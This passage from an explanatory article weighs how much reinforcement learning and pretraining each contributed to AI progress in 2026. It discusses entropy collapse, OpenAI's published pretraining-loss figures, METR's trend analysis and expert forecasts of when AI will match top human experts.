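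O'Neill wasn't sure that models trained this way could find whatever starts the next curve. His example was the move from DeepMind's plan to reach intelligence through games to OpenAI's work on predicting the next word of ordinary text. He didn't think anyone could have found next-word prediction by optimising the goals researchers already had. Schulman recalled that some people at OpenAI in its early days expected next-word prediction to fail, because the important parts of a text seemed to account for so little of the score that noise would drown them out. They were wrong, which is a reason for caution about Ord's and Dwarkesh's arguments that RL supplies too little information.

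The discussion also covered move 37 and *entropy collapse*. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, and it collapses when RL makes a model try the same few things every time. Suppose a model has ten approaches to a problem and uses each 10% of the time. A group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of including any particular approach. If RL raises one approach to 91% and leaves the others at 1% each, the chance for each of the others falls to 15%. Training has made the model more reliable but less likely to find a better approach.

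Schulman sees this loss of variety in creative writing, where models trained with RL keep reusing the same themes and character names. The loss might be smaller in mathematics, which has proof checkers, unlike writing. The 2026 proofs show that it hasn't prevented discoveries there, but not how many ideas the models have stopped trying.

The three also estimated how long AI would take to surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer. Schulman said three to four years, Millidge about five, and O'Neill five to ten.

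### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of its models since GPT-3.5. These measurements make RL's contribution harder to isolate. Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It is the average of −log *p* over the tokens in that text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

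overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss OpenAI measured on its own computer code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

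RL can't directly explain this fall in pretraining loss. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL stage. By the time models began solving famous problems, developers were therefore applying RL to much better pretrained models than they had a year earlier. The finished models would probably have improved even if developers hadn't changed their RL methods.

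The years before 2026 are better evidence for RL. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of that gain came from RL.

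Progress in general also sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's progress sped up later for the same reason, when it began large-scale RL for reasoning. But these comparisons combine the effects of RL and longer thinking, so they don't show that RL caused all of the speedup either.

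RL could clearly add a lot to an old pretrained model, but the most famous discoveries came only after pretrained models improved. The most likely explanation is that RL and pretraining work together. Shen and colleagues found that better pretraining of their chess models led to better results after RL. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pretraining the larger role in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. AlphaGo Zero was close to the opposite case, since it had no pretraining.

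But the loss figures have weaknesses. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI admits that it used a small amount of test data, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. gw accepts the improvement but thinks that OpenAI released the benefits of two years of research all at once, in a model from about March 2026. If so, the fall in loss may be partly a one-off.

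Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") reports that two capability indices show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a better pretrained model may not bring an equal gain once models can think at length. This weakens the case for giving pretraining most of the credit, just as the loss figures weaken the case for RL.

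Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss until they can monitor their models better. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that such a limit would push developers to get more out of RL instead. If the limit held pretraining still while RL continued to grow, and models kept finding new methods, it would be much easier to credit RL with those discoveries.
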